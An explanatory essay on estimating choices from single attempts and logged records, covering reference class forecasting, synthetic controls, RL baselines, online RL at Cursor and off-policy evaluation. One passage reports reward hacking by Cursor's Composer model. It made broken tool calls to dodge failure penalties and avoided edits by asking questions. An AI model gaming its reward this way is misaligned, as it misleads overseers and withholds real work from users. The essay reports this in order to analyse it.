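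Because of that zero, the choice depends heavily on which results count as positive. Gilboa and Schmeidler use an *aspiration level*, a standard that separates satisfactory results from disappointing ones. Suppose a firm has used only supplier B, for ten equally similar orders, and seven arrived on time. If its aspiration level is 0.6, each on-time delivery counts +0.4 and each late one −0.6, so B's total is +1. The firm stays with B and never learns that A is better. If its aspiration level is 0.75, B's total is −0.5, and the firm tries A. In *Case-Based Optimization*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1993) prove that choosers who adjust their aspirations both ambitiously and realistically learn to maximise expected utility, provided the problem repeats for long enough, a condition that a one-shot decision cannot meet.

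The formula can be applied with any similarity weights, including bad ones. *A Graph-based Similarity Function for CBDT* (2021) sets out conditions that similarity judgments might satisfy, such as symmetry, which means that one problem resembles a second as much as the second resembles the first. A firm could meet that condition and still treat two orders as similar because their invoices were the same colour. Choosing the weights is a finer-grained version of the reference class problem.

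Judging how similar past cases are to the current one can improve forecasts. In *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012) compared ways of using past cases. In their study of private-equity investments, using a whole reference class worked better than using a few analogies familiar to the decision-maker. In their study of film revenues, forecasts that weighted the members of a reference class by similarity were more accurate than regression models.

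### Forecasting a project from its predecessors

People often neglect past cases even when they have them. In *Timid choices and bold forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argue that decision-makers tend to treat each problem as unique and to forecast from their plans for it. This approach, which they call the inside view, produces overly optimistic forecasts. *Reference class forecasting* instead takes the outside view. The forecaster finds similar finished projects, measures how far their costs exceeded the estimates, and adjusts the new estimate accordingly.

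Bent Flyvbjerg, who brought the method into infrastructure planning, calculated such adjustments for railways. *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reports that past data implied adding 40% to the estimate for an even chance of staying within budget, and 68% to reduce the risk of an overrun to 10%. A railway estimated at £1 billion would therefore need a budget of £1.68 billion for a 90% chance of staying within it. Britain made the method compulsory for large government projects in 2003. Flyvbjerg's *From Nobel Prize to project management* reports that the American Planning Association endorsed it in 2005.

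*Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) is the best-known test of the British policy. An earlier government study of 50 large public projects had found an average overrun of 38%. For 39 transport projects approved after the policy changed, Park found an average of 5%. The forecasts were supposed to give each project an even chance of staying within budget, and 62% of the projects did. In the United States, where planners used a different method and aimed for a 70% chance, only 53% of 68 projects stayed within budget.

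This is good evidence that British budgets became more realistic on average. It is weaker evidence that the method caused all of the improvement, because the earlier projects were not limited to transport and Park had only published averages for them. Park's own data also omit cancelled projects and cost increases during early planning. With 39 projects, the difference between 62% and the 50% target could be due to chance, but the American shortfall is too large for chance to explain.

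The British overruns also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points and a range from 58% under budget to 176% over. An adjustment applied to a whole class corrects the average but doesn't show which projects will go wrong. If A and B are both regional hauliers, and regional hauliers deliver on time 75% of the time, the method gives each a 0.75 probability of delivering on time. The firm then has a baseline for its order, but no reason to prefer either supplier.

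Cantarelli and colleagues reviewed 61 articles and found the evidence for the method positive overall but mixed. One study found that the method outperformed other methods only when the past projects were similar enough to the new one. Another, of 52 projects, found that matching on more characteristics improved accuracy but made the results less reliable, because fewer projects matched. A study of 57 hydropower projects found that the method would have blocked some dams whose costs exceeded their benefits, but also some worthwhile ones, and would not have improved the projects' economic performance overall. Sponsors who know that someone will adjust their estimates upwards may also submit lower ones.

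### Building a comparison for one country

Large public decisions often affect a single region or country, and no other country may be similar enough to serve as a comparison. A *synthetic control* is a weighted mix of several. Abadie (2021), in *Using Synthetic Controls*, explains the method through the reunification of Germany in 1990. Nobody could observe how the West German economy would have developed without reunification, so the estimate for each later year is

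w₁Y₁ + w₂Y₂ + … + w_J Y_J,

where Y₁ to Y_J are the incomes per head of J other countries in that year. No weight may be negative, and the weights add up to 1. The researchers choose them so that the mix resembles West Germany as closely as possible before 1990, without using any later results. The estimated effect is West Germany's actual income minus that of the mix.

The best mix of countries was 42% Austria, 22% United States, 16% Japan, 11% Switzerland and 9% Netherlands. Its income per head averaged $15,802 in the 1980s, compared with $15,809 for West Germany. Austria, the most similar single country, averaged $14,817, and the simple average of the 16 available countries was $13,669. The mix also followed West German income closely from 1960 to 1990.

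A long match of this kind can partly make up for missing information. If two economies differ in some unrecorded way that affects growth, their paths should eventually diverge, so a mix that stays close to the real economy for thirty years probably shares its important features. A match over a few years may be a coincidence, especially if the researchers had many countries to choose from. *Synthetic Controls in Action* (Abadie and Vives-i-Bastida, 2022) offers principles for avoiding such over-fitting. One check is to choose the weights using only the earlier years and see whether the mix predicts the rest of the period before the event.

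Researchers can also repeat the analysis for each comparison country, as if that country had reunified. If West Germany's departure from its mix is unusually large compared with the others, chance is a less likely explanation. But with 17 countries in all, even the largest departure gives a p-value of 1/17, or about 0.06, so the test cannot reach the usual 5% threshold.

The method has other limits. If reunification also harmed Austria, the mix would fall along with West Germany and the estimate would understate the damage. A country that is extreme in some respect may have no good match. West Germany's inflation, for example, averaged only 2.6%, compared with 3.5% for the mix. Small effects also can't be distinguished from the ordinary ups and downs of a single economy.

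A synthetic control needs an earlier history to match, which a single supplier order doesn't have. If the firm had moved one factory's supplies from B to A, and had several years of monthly delivery records for all its factories, it could build one from the factories that stayed with B.

### When the past cases are the wrong ones

Pooling similar decisions can mislead a reviewer when the records omit the fact that decided the choice. Suppose the adviser hears that A's drivers have voted to strike and chooses B. The firm's records show only that A's rate is 0.8 and B's is 0.7, so a reviewer who pools similar orders would call the choice a mistake. The orders are exchangeable given what the reviewer knows, but not for the adviser, who knew about the strike vote. Pooling more orders would not correct the reviewer's judgment. Unrecorded causes like this also distort comparisons between options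 in logged decisions.

Conditions may also have changed since the earlier cases. *The Outside View* (Mauboussin, 2009) looks at racehorses that had won the first two races of the American Triple Crown. Before 1950, nearly 90% of them won the third, but afterwards only three of twenty did. Mauboussin suggests that better breeding and larger fields made the task harder. An average over both periods would not describe either one. A change this large shows up after a few races, but if A's on-time rate fell from 0.8 to 0.7, the firm would need more than a hundred orders to detect it reliably. Until then, it would be pooling new orders with old ones that no longer resembled them.

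Sometimes no past case is close, and the similarity is only verbal. *The Outside View's Domain*, a forum post written partly as a dialogue, borrows Plato's argument that since waking comes from sleeping and sleeping from waking, life must come from death as death comes from life. When another speaker in the dialogue objects that these are different things, Plato accuses him of making excuses to avoid the outside view. The joke reflects a real difficulty, since "this case is different" is sometimes correct and sometimes just the optimism that Kahneman and Lovallo describe.

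Flyvbjerg argues that the outside view helps most with non-routine projects, by which he means projects that are new to a particular place or organisation. A city building its first underground railway, for example, can learn from cities that already have one. Fusion power plants, however, are new everywhere. Cantarelli and colleagues cite a proposal to forecast their costs from other projects of similar novelty and complexity. This assumes that novelty and complexity affect the cost more than anything peculiar to fusion does, and nobody can test this assumption until someone has built a few plants.

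## How can a reinforcement learner update from a single attempt?

A reinforcement learner can adjust its policy after one attempt. If the result was better than expected, it makes the option it chose more likely, and if the result was worse, it makes that option less likely. The adjustment is proportional to the difference:

change in θ = η × (r − b) × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ is the policy's parameters, its adjustable numbers. The situation is s, the chosen option is a, and π(a | s) is the probability the policy gave that option. The result is r and the baseline is b. The last term, ∇ log π(a | s), is the direction to move the parameters to make that choice more likely, and η sets the step size. This is a *policy gradient* method.

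Suppose the adviser starts by tossing a coin between suppliers A and B, and uses the baseline of 0.75. Its only parameter is the log-odds of choosing A, and η is 1. A single order then has one of four effects:

| Choice and result | Chance of that result | Result minus baseline | New probability of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, on time | 0.8 | +0.25 | 53% |
| A, late | 0.2 | −0.75 | 41% |
| B, on time | 0.7 | +0.25 | 47% |
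| B, late | 0.3 | −0.75 | 59% |

B is the worse supplier, but when the adviser chooses it, the update makes B more likely to be chosen again in 70% of cases. Late deliveries outweigh these updates because each one shifts the adviser's preference three times as much. The average of r − b is each supplier's advantage, −0.05 for B and +0.05 for A, so the adviser comes to prefer A, but only over many comparable orders. If the steps are small enough that it keeps choosing each supplier about equally often, the chance that the updates have pushed it towards B on balance is roughly one in four after 20 orders, one in nine after 100, and 2% after 300.

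### What the baseline contributes

GRPO computes the baseline b by replaying the same prompt several times. A learner with only one attempt must get its baseline another way or do without one.

The adviser can learn without a baseline, because the baseline doesn't affect the average update. If b is 0, an on-time delivery reinforces whichever supplier made it and a late delivery has no effect. Supplier A still gains on B because it is on time more often. But the updates are noisier, so the adviser needs about 1,200 orders before the average update is two standard errors from zero, compared with about 300 at a baseline of 0.75. At a baseline of 0.5 it needs about 400, so a rough baseline can provide most of the benefit.

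However, the baseline must not depend on the option chosen. If the adviser compared each option's deliveries with that option's own average, 0.8 for A and 0.7 for B, r − b would average zero for both, and the adviser would never learn to prefer A.

In practice, training without a baseline can fail. In *FlashREINFORCE*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to solve mathematics problems with a Python interpreter. One version learned only from its successes, as a learner does when rewards are 0 or 1 and there is no baseline. It averaged 9.8% on three benchmarks and stopped using the interpreter. Another version compared each result with the average of its batch, the set of attempts used for one update. It averaged 36.2% and used the interpreter about three times per problem.

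### Averaging over other problems

A batch average can be computed without a second attempt at any situation, but it ignores differences in difficulty. Suppose half of the firm's orders are easy, with on-time rates of 1.0 for A and 0.9 for B, and half are hard, with rates of 0.6 and 0.5. The batch average is 0.75 for every order, although an adviser choosing between them by coin toss should expect 0.95 on easy orders and 0.55 on hard ones. An on-time delivery on an easy order therefore gets too much credit. This adds noise without favouring either supplier, and the adviser needs about 300 orders instead of the 230 or so it would need with accurate baselines.

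Hu and colleagues found a similarly small loss in accuracy in a controlled comparison. For each update, one model made a single attempt at each of 128 problems and used the batch average, while the other made four attempts at each of 32 problems and used the average for each problem. The single-attempt model was ahead by 0.43 percentage points over 30 evaluations on competition mathematics, but the four-attempt model was ahead by 0.22 over the last seven. Both gaps were smaller than the typical change in accuracy from one evaluation to the next, about 0.8 points. However, the training problems were limited to those the model initially solved between 20% and 80% of the time. A single average fits such problems fairly well because the easiest and hardest have been removed, and real decisions aren't filtered this way.

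The length of the attempts also affects the update. Language models write in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and failed attempts are often longer than successful ones. If every token in the batch has equal weight, long failures dominate the update. When Hu and colleagues switched to weighting tokens equally, the share of answers that reached the length limit rose from 19% to 45% within about 150 updates. Giving each attempt equal weight prevented this.

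A weighted average can take difficulty into account. *BASIS* (Gong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) starts with an estimate of the model's success rate on each problem, then scales it up or down according to how the model did on the other problems in the batch. In their tests, this baseline had a mean squared error 69% lower than that of a plain batch average, and also lower than that of an average over eight attempts at the same problem. However, a one-shot decision allows neither the initial estimates, which come from attempts at every problem before training begins, nor the error measurements, for which the model attempted each problem 256 times.

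### A running record for each problem

Some researchers keep a record of earlier results on each problem, mainly to speed up training. Attempts at the same task can take very different amounts of time, and GRPO has to wait for the slowest one in each group. Xu and Ding (2025), in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, also report that the share of attempts in uninformative groups, where every attempt has the same result, grew from about 60% to over 80% in their GRPO run.

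The method SPO makes one attempt per prompt and compares the result with a baseline from a running record for that prompt. The record holds weighted counts of successes and failures, and the baseline is the share of successes. After each attempt, SPO multiplies both counts by a number between 0.875 and 0.96 and adds the new result. The multiplier is smaller when the model has changed more since it last saw the prompt, so results from an outdated version of the model lose weight faster.

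Suppose a prompt's record is 6 successes and 2 failures, which gives a baseline of 0.75. If the next attempt succeeds, r − b is +0.25. Multiplying the old counts by 0.875 and adding the new success gives 6.25 and 1.75, so the next baseline is 0.78. SPO reads the baseline before adding the new result, so an attempt never affects its own baseline. SPO also standardises the differences across the batch and chooses prompts with uncertain success rates more often.

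Xu and Ding compared SPO with GRPO on an eight-billion-parameter model and five mathematics competitions. When the model answered each question 32 times and gave its most common answer, SPO scored 63.8% and GRPO 60.4%. Single answers were about equally accurate on average, at 56.0% and 55.7%. The record cut the variance of the learning signal nearly in half compared with raw rewards. In a simulation of tasks with very uneven durations, collecting a batch without groups was 4.35 times as fast.

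They also tested SPO without the record. This version still standardised rewards across the batch, which subtracts the batch average, but it did much worse. That seems to conflict with the success of the batch average in Hu and colleagues' experiments. The weighting of long attempts may explain part of the difference, but the models and training data also differed.

*SPO++* (Ruan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) identifies a related problem in SPO. SPO weights each attempt equally when it standardises results, but weights each token equally when it updates the model. SPO++ uses token weights for both steps. It also dates each result by the version of the model that produced it, so that a slow attempt doesn't count as recent evidence merely because it finished late.

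The researchers tested both methods on small models, with three to five matched runs per setting. In ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, SPO++ raised average reward over the whole of training from 0.53 to 0.72 for the smaller model and from 0.52 to 0.68 for the larger one. In mathematics, it raised average reward only from 0.22 to 0.24. The ALFWorld gains were smaller at the end of training, and their spread was about as large as their average, so the evidence that SPO++ speeds up learning is stronger than the evidence that it improves the final result. In a separate short test, changing only the weighting raised a measure of early learning by about 11 points.

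Both methods assume that the same prompt will come up again. The ALFWorld experiments used 128 tasks and 6,400 attempts, an average of 50 attempts per task. Ruan and colleagues list "repeatable task identities" and a set of initial estimates among their method's requirements. SPO gets its initial estimates from eight attempts at every prompt before training. Without them, training was unstable at first and never fully caught up. If a firm will never place a particular supplier order again, the record for that order would be empty when the adviser needed it, and any result added afterward would never be used. The adviser would have to use a batch average or a prediction instead.

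### Predicting the baseline for a new situation

A *value model* is a second model that learns to predict the result from a description of the situation. It can give a baseline for a prompt it has never seen, because it generalises from others. In *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a value model alongside the policy. As the policy improves, old predictions become too low, so they updated the value model twice for each policy update. They also trained it beforehand on a large amount of data.

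On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the resulting policy reached 97.3%. A version that averaged the eight most recent results on each prompt, a simpler record than SPO's, reached 79.8%. GRPO with the same stabilising technique reached 93.5%, so a good prediction did at least as well as real repetitions in this test. The developers of GLM-5.2, a large open model, used the method in its training.

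Hou and colleagues also simulated a stream of users whose taste in writing changed twice during training. A value model recovered from each change faster than an average of the last 128 rewards, which still reflected the old taste. The simulated users were another language model that judged quality and style, so the test shows adaptation to a changing reward more than to people.

A value model needn't train alongside the policy. *$V_0$* (2026) presents a model that estimates a policy's chance of success before the attempt begins. *$V_{0.5}$* (2026) explains that this model takes a list of other prompts and the policy's results on them, then predicts the result for the new prompt. If the policy changes, only the list has to change. This comes close to what a one-shot decision requires, if the earlier prompts resemble the new one. Choosing comparable cases is again a reference class problem,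 and as with shrinkage towards a group average, the prediction can be right on average but wrong for this case.

A model can also predict the outcome of each option separately. In *Iterative Policy Optimization*, Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025) apply this to conversations. They deploy a policy, record a batch of complete conversations and train a model to predict the final outcome from the conversation so far and a candidate reply. They then generate several replies to the same message, score them with the model, and train the policy as if the scores were actual outcomes. Finally, they deploy the improved policy and repeat the cycle.

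This method resembles GRPO but uses predictions in place of repeated attempts. The predictions are reliable only for replies similar to those the deployed policy gave, so if the policy nearly always replies in the same way, the predictive model has little data on other replies. Jiang and colleagues suggest deliberately varying the tone and length of the policy's replies. They tested the method on six negotiation tasks between language models, so it remains unclear how well it works with people.

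### Cursor's training on live users

Cursor has used single attempts on a large scale to train Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a simplified version of its reward: 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if they reject it, and 0 if the model shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25, so the model does best by showing one only when p is above 25%.

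The update formula is unbiased only if the results come from the policy being updated, so Cursor has to release each new version to users before it can make the next update. For Tab, this cycle takes one and a half to two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the second figure is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), and the benefit was fewer unwanted ones.

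Cursor updates its coding assistant, Composer, in a cycle that takes about five hours. It collects billions of tokens of interactions, converts users' reactions into rewards, updates the model and tests it before release. Jackson and colleagues report that in a randomized comparison among users, edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's code, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the model responded 10.3% faster.

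Changes this small take a lot of data to detect. If 10% of interactions originally led to a dissatisfied message, a relative fall of 3.13% would bring the figure to about 9.7%. Detecting that fall with the error rates used to compare the two unknown suppliers would take about 140,000 interactions with each version. A company with Cursor's traffic can collect that many quickly, but most systems that make decisions about people can't. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a health app can send each person only a limited number of messages, and that someone who finds them annoying may delete the app.

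Training also exposed two flaws in Composer's reward:

- Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, such as one for reading files. Composer learned to make broken requests on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided the penalty for failure. Cursor now counts these requests as failures.
- Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it received no penalty for code it didn't write. It learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, and its rate of editing fell steeply. Cursor noticed this in its monitoring and changed the reward.

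The first flaw could also occur in the supplier example. Suppose the firm discarded the record of any order with an incomplete form. An adviser who expected a late delivery could leave a box empty and avoid the −0.75. A better baseline would not help, because the discarded results would never reach the learner.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to cheat than a benchmark, and that each attempt to game the reward works as a bug report. This is true of tricks that annoy users or disturb a number someone monitors, as the drop in editing did, but it is less reassuring about harm that users don't notice. Composer gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, while a security flaw in an edit the user keeps may not be discovered until a year later. A user who doesn't complain may be satisfied or may have given up. Cursor also can't tell from these reactions whether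 a different edit would have served the same user better. It expects longer tasks to bring rarer but clearer feedback, since users will judge a finished piece of work.

### Learning from what users write

Many real interactions produce no numerical reward. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) notes that they usually return text, such as an error message or a description of what happened, which standard reinforcement learning can't use directly.

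*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to use such text, Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction (RLHI). The researchers classified the user messages in a million ChatGPT conversations. About 27% of messages asked for another attempt and gave some feedback, while only 1.25% expressed satisfaction. A learner that used only expressions of satisfaction would therefore have very little data.

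One version of RLHI shows the model its unsatisfactory answer and the user's complaint, and has it write a better answer. Training then makes the new answer more likely and the original less likely. For requests that received no feedback, the other version has the model write 64 answers, and a second model scores them using a summary of what the user has liked in the past. Both versions compare answers to the same request, so they don't need a baseline. However, nobody observes how the user would have reacted to the new answers.

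An AI judge preferred the untrained model's replies to ChatGPT's original ones 32.5% of the time, and this rose to 52.0% after training on rewrites. Human judges preferred the trained models to the untrained one in 73% to 74% of cases. The users' comments were useful mainly when a reward model filtered out poor rewrites. With the filter, the first method improved by 23.4 points on the user-based test, compared with only 2.5 points without it. Jin and colleagues trained on a fixed set of conversations, and suggest that a model updated during live use would gain more.

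### The case for never stopping

In *Position*, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue that systems should keep learning after deployment whenever they still receive a trustworthy reward and face a world too complex to master in advance. A fixed policy performs worse as conditions and goals change, new situations arise, and the system's own actions alter its surroundings. Developers can retrain it periodically, but performance suffers until someone decides to.

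This mathematical framework drops the usual assumption that a learner can return to an earlier state. Each new event adds to the learner's history, so it never faces the same history twice. It can still learn by compressing its history into a simpler description that different histories can share. This pools experience from those histories, and the learner's progress depends on whether the shared description keeps the relevant facts.

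In 2021, Lyft introduced a system that learns continually as it matches drivers with passengers. Each match moves a driver, which changes the matches possible next, but Lyft makes hundreds of millions of matches a year. The system increased annual revenue by over $30 million. Before launching it worldwide, Lyft alternated between the old and new policies to measure the difference, partly because its engineers found that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult".

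One of the main objections to continual learning is that each update may introduce a new fault, whereas developers can test a fixed policy thoroughly before release. Behdin and colleagues reply that a fixed policy also becomes unsafe as the world changes, and they recommend continuous monitoring with an older policy as a fallback. Their reply is strongest where faults show up quickly in the reward, as a bad match does at Lyft. They accept that their argument doesn't extend to systems without a reliable reward, and that delayed rewards make learning harder. A board that approves one merger in ten years, and waits several more to see how it turned out, would gain almost nothing from continual learning.

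## Can past records show what other choices would have achieved?

A system that learns in live use has to make many decisions, and some turn out badly while it learns. *Off-policy evaluation* instead uses records of decisions made under an old policy (the *behaviour policy*) to estimate how a new one (the *target policy*) would have performed. Taufiq gives the example of a doctor who wants to assess a new treatment when a randomized trial would be too slow, too expensive or unethical.

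Suppose a firm has a log of 200 orders. For each order, it chose supplier A at random with probability 0.1, and supplier B otherwise. A delivered 16 of its 20 orders on time, and B delivered 126 of its 180. The firm wants to know how many orders would have arrived on time if it had always chosen A.

### Three ways to use a log

*Inverse propensity weighting* gives extra weight to results that the old policy produced less often than the new one would. The *propensity* is the probability with which the decision-maker chose a given option in a given situation. The estimate is

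V = (1/n) Σ [π(a | s) / μ(a | s)] × r,

where the sum runs over the n logged decisions, s is the situation, a is the option chosen and r is the result. The target policy gives that option probability π(a | s), and the propensity is μ(a | s). For a policy of always choosing A, each order with A gets a weight of 1/0.1 = 10, and each order with B gets a weight of zero. The estimate is 16 × 10 / 200 = 0.80. If one more of A's deliveries had been late, it would have been 0.75. In a log where A had handled all 200 orders, one more late delivery would have changed the result by only 0.005.

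*On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (Yin, Wang and Wang, 2025) splits this estimator's squared error into one part from noisy results and another from the random mix of situations and choices. In the supplier log these parts are about 0.008 and 0.029, for a standard error of 0.19. Most of the error therefore comes from chance variation in how many orders A received. If A had happened to receive 30 orders and delivered 24 on time, the estimate would have been 1.2, which is impossible for an on-time rate. Dividing by the total weight instead of n corrects this, giving 24/30 = 0.80, and reduces the standard error to about 0.09.

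The weights matter more when the old policy's choices depended on the situation. Suppose, as before, that half the orders are easy (on-time rates of 1.0 for A and 0.9 for B) and half are hard (0.6 and 0.5). The firm chose A for 5 of the 100 easy orders, all of which arrived on time, and for 15 of the 100 hard ones, 9 of which arrived on time. A's raw on-time rate is 14/20, or 0.70, slightly below B's 0.71, although A is better at both kinds of order. With weights of 20 for easy orders and 6.67 for hard ones, the estimate for A returns to 0.80.

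The *direct method* uses the log to fit a model, r̂(s, a), that predicts the result of each option in each situation. It then averages the predictions for the options the target policy would choose:

V = (1/n) Σ r̂(s, π(s)).

A model that learns A's rates on easy and hard orders separately gives 0.80, but one that ignores difficulty gives 0.70. Miroslav Dudík, John Langford and Lihong Li point out in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2011) that such models are built without regard to the target policy, so they may be accurate mainly where accuracy doesn't matter for evaluating that policy. Here, 180 of the 200 results are for B. Weighting is usually less prone to bias than modelling, because organisations tend to know more about how they made their choices than about what determines the results.

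Dudík, Langford and Li combine the two methods in the *doubly robust* estimator, which starts with the model's predictions and uses the weights to correct its errors:

V = (1/n) Σ { r̂(s, π(s)) + [π(a | s) / μ(a | s)] × [r − r̂(s, a)] }.

Suppose the model wrongly predicts 0.70 for A on every order. A's 5 easy deliveries each did 0.30 better than predicted, and with a weight of 20 they add 30. Its 15 hard deliveries did 0.10 worse on average, and with a weight of 6.67 they subtract 10. The net correction is 20/200 = 0.10, which raises the estimate to 0.80. If the model is right and the weights are wrong, the prediction errors average zero, so the correction does too. The estimate is therefore right on average if either the model or the weights are right. If both are slightly wrong, their errors multiply, as a lemma in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (2015) shows. For example,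 a model that is off by 0.10 and weights that are off by 10% give a bias of about 0.01.

### Options the old policy never tried

All three estimators need *overlap*, which *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data* (2026) defines as μ(a | s) being above zero wherever π(a | s) is. In any given situation, the old policy μ must have had some chance of choosing every option that the new policy π might choose.

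Suppose the firm had used A for 20% of easy orders and never for hard ones. The log would contain 20 easy orders with A, all on time, each with a weight of 5. Weighting would give an on-time rate of 20 × 5 / 200 = 0.50, because the hard orders contribute nothing. A direct model fitted to A's easy orders might predict 1.0 for hard ones too. The true rate is 0.80, and a larger log would not bring either estimate closer to it.

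People who make decisions one at a time rarely choose at random. A careful buyer picks whichever supplier looks better for each order, so every propensity is 0 or 1 and there is no overlap. Buyers with different habits can create some overlap if they handle similar orders and the firm doesn't send the difficult ones to particular buyers. A firm can also create overlap deliberately. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, note that systems such as recommenders often include a small amount of random choice so that their logs will be useful later. If supplier A's late-delivery rate turned out to be 0.1 higher than B's, sending A a random 10% of orders would cause, on average, one extra late delivery per hundred orders. Randomising may be unacceptable when the decision is a surgical operation or a merger.

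Weak overlap also causes problems. If the firm had chosen A only 1% of the time, the log would be expected to contain about two orders with A, each with a weight of 100, and a single delivery would move the estimate by 0.5. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) examines this problem for rules that share out a limited number of equally costly places. When the old and new policies favored similar choices, weighting was typically biased by more than 10% in 8% of the settings tested. When they favored different choices, that share rose to 32%. Making the old policy less random had little effect over the range tested, as long as both policies favored similar choices.

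An analyst can detect weak overlap before trusting an estimate, using only the logged choices and propensities. A common measure is the *effective sample size*, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. In the example with easy and hard orders, A's 20 deliveries count as only 15 equally weighted ones because their weights are unequal.

Another way to fill the gaps is to predict what the untried options would have done. *APRIL* (Mandyam, Limaye and colleagues, 2025) used language models to do this for hospital patients who needed potassium or sodium. If a patient had received 20 units of potassium, for example, a model would read the patient's record and predict what their blood potassium level would have been after 40 units. A fixed formula turned the predicted level into a reward, which was highest inside the normal range. The researchers added these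 predictions to the real records and applied the direct method.

One test used low-dose patients' records to evaluate high-dose treatment, with very little overlap between the two groups' doses. Language models' predictions reduced the error by up to 83% for potassium and 49% for sodium. Another test used women's records to evaluate the treatment of men, but their doses were so similar that there was little error to remove. The gains levelled off after about 700 predictions for potassium and 500 for sodium, and combining two language models did no better than using the better one alone.

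These predictions add medical knowledge that the log doesn't contain, and their value depends on how good that knowledge is. Mandyam and colleagues could check individual predictions only for doses that patients had actually received. They also chose treatments with fairly predictable effects and a reward that depends on a single laboratory value. A model predicting how a rejected merger would have turned out would have much less established knowledge to use.

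### Long sequences of choices

Many decisions come in sequences, such as a course of treatment or a conversation. For these, inverse propensity weighting multiplies the ratios π(a | s) / μ(a | s) from every step to get one weight for the whole sequence.

Suppose a log contains sequences of 20 choices between two options, each made by tossing a coin, and a firm wants to evaluate one fixed plan for all 20. Each logged sequence has a 1 in 2²⁰ chance of matching the plan, or about one in a million. A log of 10,000 sequences has only a 1% chance of containing a match. The estimate is zero if there is no match and about 105 if there is one successful match, although a success rate can't exceed 1. The method is unbiased because the rare enormous estimates balance the zeros, but no single estimate is useful. Researchers call this the *curse of horizon*.

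Jiang and Xie point out that the curse applies even when the log clearly contains the answer. If each choice has the same effect whatever came before it, 10,000 sequences provide 200,000 choices, about half of them for each option. The firm can estimate each option's average effect very precisely and add up the effects of the choices in the plan. More generally, if what happens next depends only on the current situation and choice, an analyst can learn each step separately and combine the steps in a new order.

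Yin and colleagues report that the squared error of both weighting and the doubly robust method can grow exponentially with the number of steps. When the number of possible situations is limited, the error of the best step-by-step methods grows only with the square of the number of steps. However, if the description of each situation omits something important, such as a patient's earlier reaction to a drug, the step-by-step methods have a bias that more data won't remove.

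Weighting can still evaluate small changes to a policy. If no step's ratio exceeds 1.05, the weight for 20 steps cannot exceed 1.05²⁰, or about 2.7. A log can therefore provide good evidence about a slightly modified treatment plan even when it provides almost none about a very different one.

Language models make the problem worse, because each token in an answer counts as a step. If a new model gives every token of a 500-token answer a probability 5% lower than the old model did, the ratio for the whole answer is about 1 in 140 billion. Companies that offer models through an interface often don't reveal the probabilities. One way to avoid both problems is to learn a model of the environment and run the new agent inside it, as *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) does.

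In *OTROPE*, Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026) compare answers by meaning instead. They have AI judges score both old answers that people have rated and new answers that nobody has rated. They then convert the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and weight the old answers to resemble the new ones as closely as possible. The estimate is the judges' average score for the new answers, plus the weighted average of the judges' errors on the old ones (the human rating minus the judges' score). This has the same structure as the doubly robust estimator, with similarity in place of the ratio of probabilities.

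On human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, the method estimated GPT-4's win rate with an average error of 0.049 when it used one way of combining several small AI judges. The error was 0.088 for the doubly robust method and 0.414 for weighting alone. Both had to estimate the ratios because the probabilities were unavailable. A single much larger AI judge, without any correction, had an error of 0.153.

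The method still needs overlap, so some old answers must be close in meaning to the new ones. It also depends on the judges making similar errors on similar answers. That seems reasonable for tone or clarity, but less so for arithmetic, where two solutions can be almost identical even though only one is correct. Xiang and colleagues have so far applied the method only to single answers, not to conversations.

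### When the record omits the reason for a choice

Good overlap doesn't help if the log omits something that influenced both the choice and the result, a problem called *confounding*. Suppose the buyer in the earlier example knew which orders were hard but didn't record it. An analyst would see that the firm chose A for 10% of orders, give each of A's deliveries a weight of 10, and estimate A's on-time rate at 14 × 10 / 200 = 0.70 instead of 0.80. More orders would only make the analyst more confident in the wrong figure. The effective sample size would even rise from 15 to 20, because the weights would be equal.

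Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, list three assumptions that together make it possible to determine a policy's value from past records. The recorded result must be the one the chosen option produced, every option must have had some chance of being chosen in each kind of case (overlap), and no unrecorded factor may have influenced both the choice and the result (no unrecorded confounding). Choosing at random guarantees the third. Otherwise the analyst has to argue for it from knowledge of how people made the decisions, because records with unrecorded confounding can look exactly like records without it.

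Without any assumption about how the firm chose, the log again gives only a range. A's rate for all 200 orders lies between 16/200 = 0.08 and 196/200 = 0.98, depending on how A would have handled B's 180 orders. Econometricians call these limits *Manski bounds*, after Charles Manski. The same reasoning puts B's rate between 0.63 and 0.73, so the difference between A and B lies between −0.65 and +0.35. With two options and a result of 0 or 1, this range always has a width of 1 and includes zero, so a log can never establish which option is better on average without assumptions. Taufiq derives bounds for sequences of decisions that also hold however strong the confounding is.

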